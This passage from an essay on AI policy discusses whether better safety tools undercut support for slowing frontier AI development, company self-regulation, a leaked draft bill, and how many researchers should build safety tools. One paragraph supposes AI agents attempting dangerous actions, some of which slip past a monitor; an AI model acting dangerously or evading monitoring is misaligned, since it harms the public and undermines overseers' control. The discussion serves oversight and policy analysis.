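The main worry about combining the two approaches is that progress on safety tools could weaken support for slowing down. A company might argue that it can continue safely because its monitors are good, or that it must stay ahead because safety research needs the best models. Anthropic has used a version of the second argument. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, it commented that "you can't do safety from second place" after the leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House in September.

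A conditional pause is supposed to end when the safeguards are good enough, so OpenAI's return to training on 1 October, after it strengthened its safeguards, is not clearly an example of the first argument. The danger is that the company decides for itself when they are good enough, while losing money every day it waits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to giving companies this role at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and preparing to sell shares to the public.

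Amodei agrees that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, and wants the law to let public authorities block training that lacks adequate safeguards. But according to Tech Trenches, a draft bill that leaked in October, which Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, was much weaker. It would have let the government ask a judge to halt a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

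It is harder to find a case in which a safety tool caused someone to reject a slowdown. Trump's stated reason for rejecting one was winning, and the companies mostly cite competition with each other and with China. Amodei opposes a complete halt partly because he believes people can build AI safely, and better tools would presumably strengthen that belief. But he has become more willing to slow down as the tools have improved, because he thinks researchers can now make good use of the time. In 2026, at least, the same companies often worked on defences and asked for a slower pace.

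A builder can reduce the risk by publishing what a tool misses as well as what it catches. If a monitor detects 95 percent of agents' dangerous actions and the agents attempt 1,000 of them, about 50 go undetected. A company that reports only the 95 percent makes continued training sound safe and leaves out the number regulators could act on.

### How many people should build tools

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt based their 30 percent figure on judgement rather than calculation. They argued that tools can direct large amounts of AI labour and that work on them was neglected, whereas people in politics compete for a few means of influence. In a field of 1,000 people, their advice would put 300 on AI applications at first and more than 500 later, leaving fewer than 500 for everything else, including politics and safety research that doesn't focus on automation.

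The events of 2026 weaken one part of that reasoning by showing that political work can absorb many people at certain moments. More than 1,200 employees supported the same letter without getting in each other's way, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. Far fewer people can draft a law or negotiate with China, however. The letter also made a slowdown look more achievable than it had in March 2025, but Trump's refusal made it look less achievable, so it isn't clear whether the right share for tools is now higher or lower than 30 percent.

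The choice of tools probably matters more than the exact share. If all 300 people built forecasting and negotiation software for ministries, they would do little to help anyone check whether a rival had stopped training. If 50 of them worked on measuring capabilities, detecting large training runs and letting evaluators inspect a company without exposing its secrets, the field would be better prepared for an agreement. Much of that work would be useful even without an agreement, because a company that can monitor its own agents and protect its models from theft is safer whether or not it slows down.
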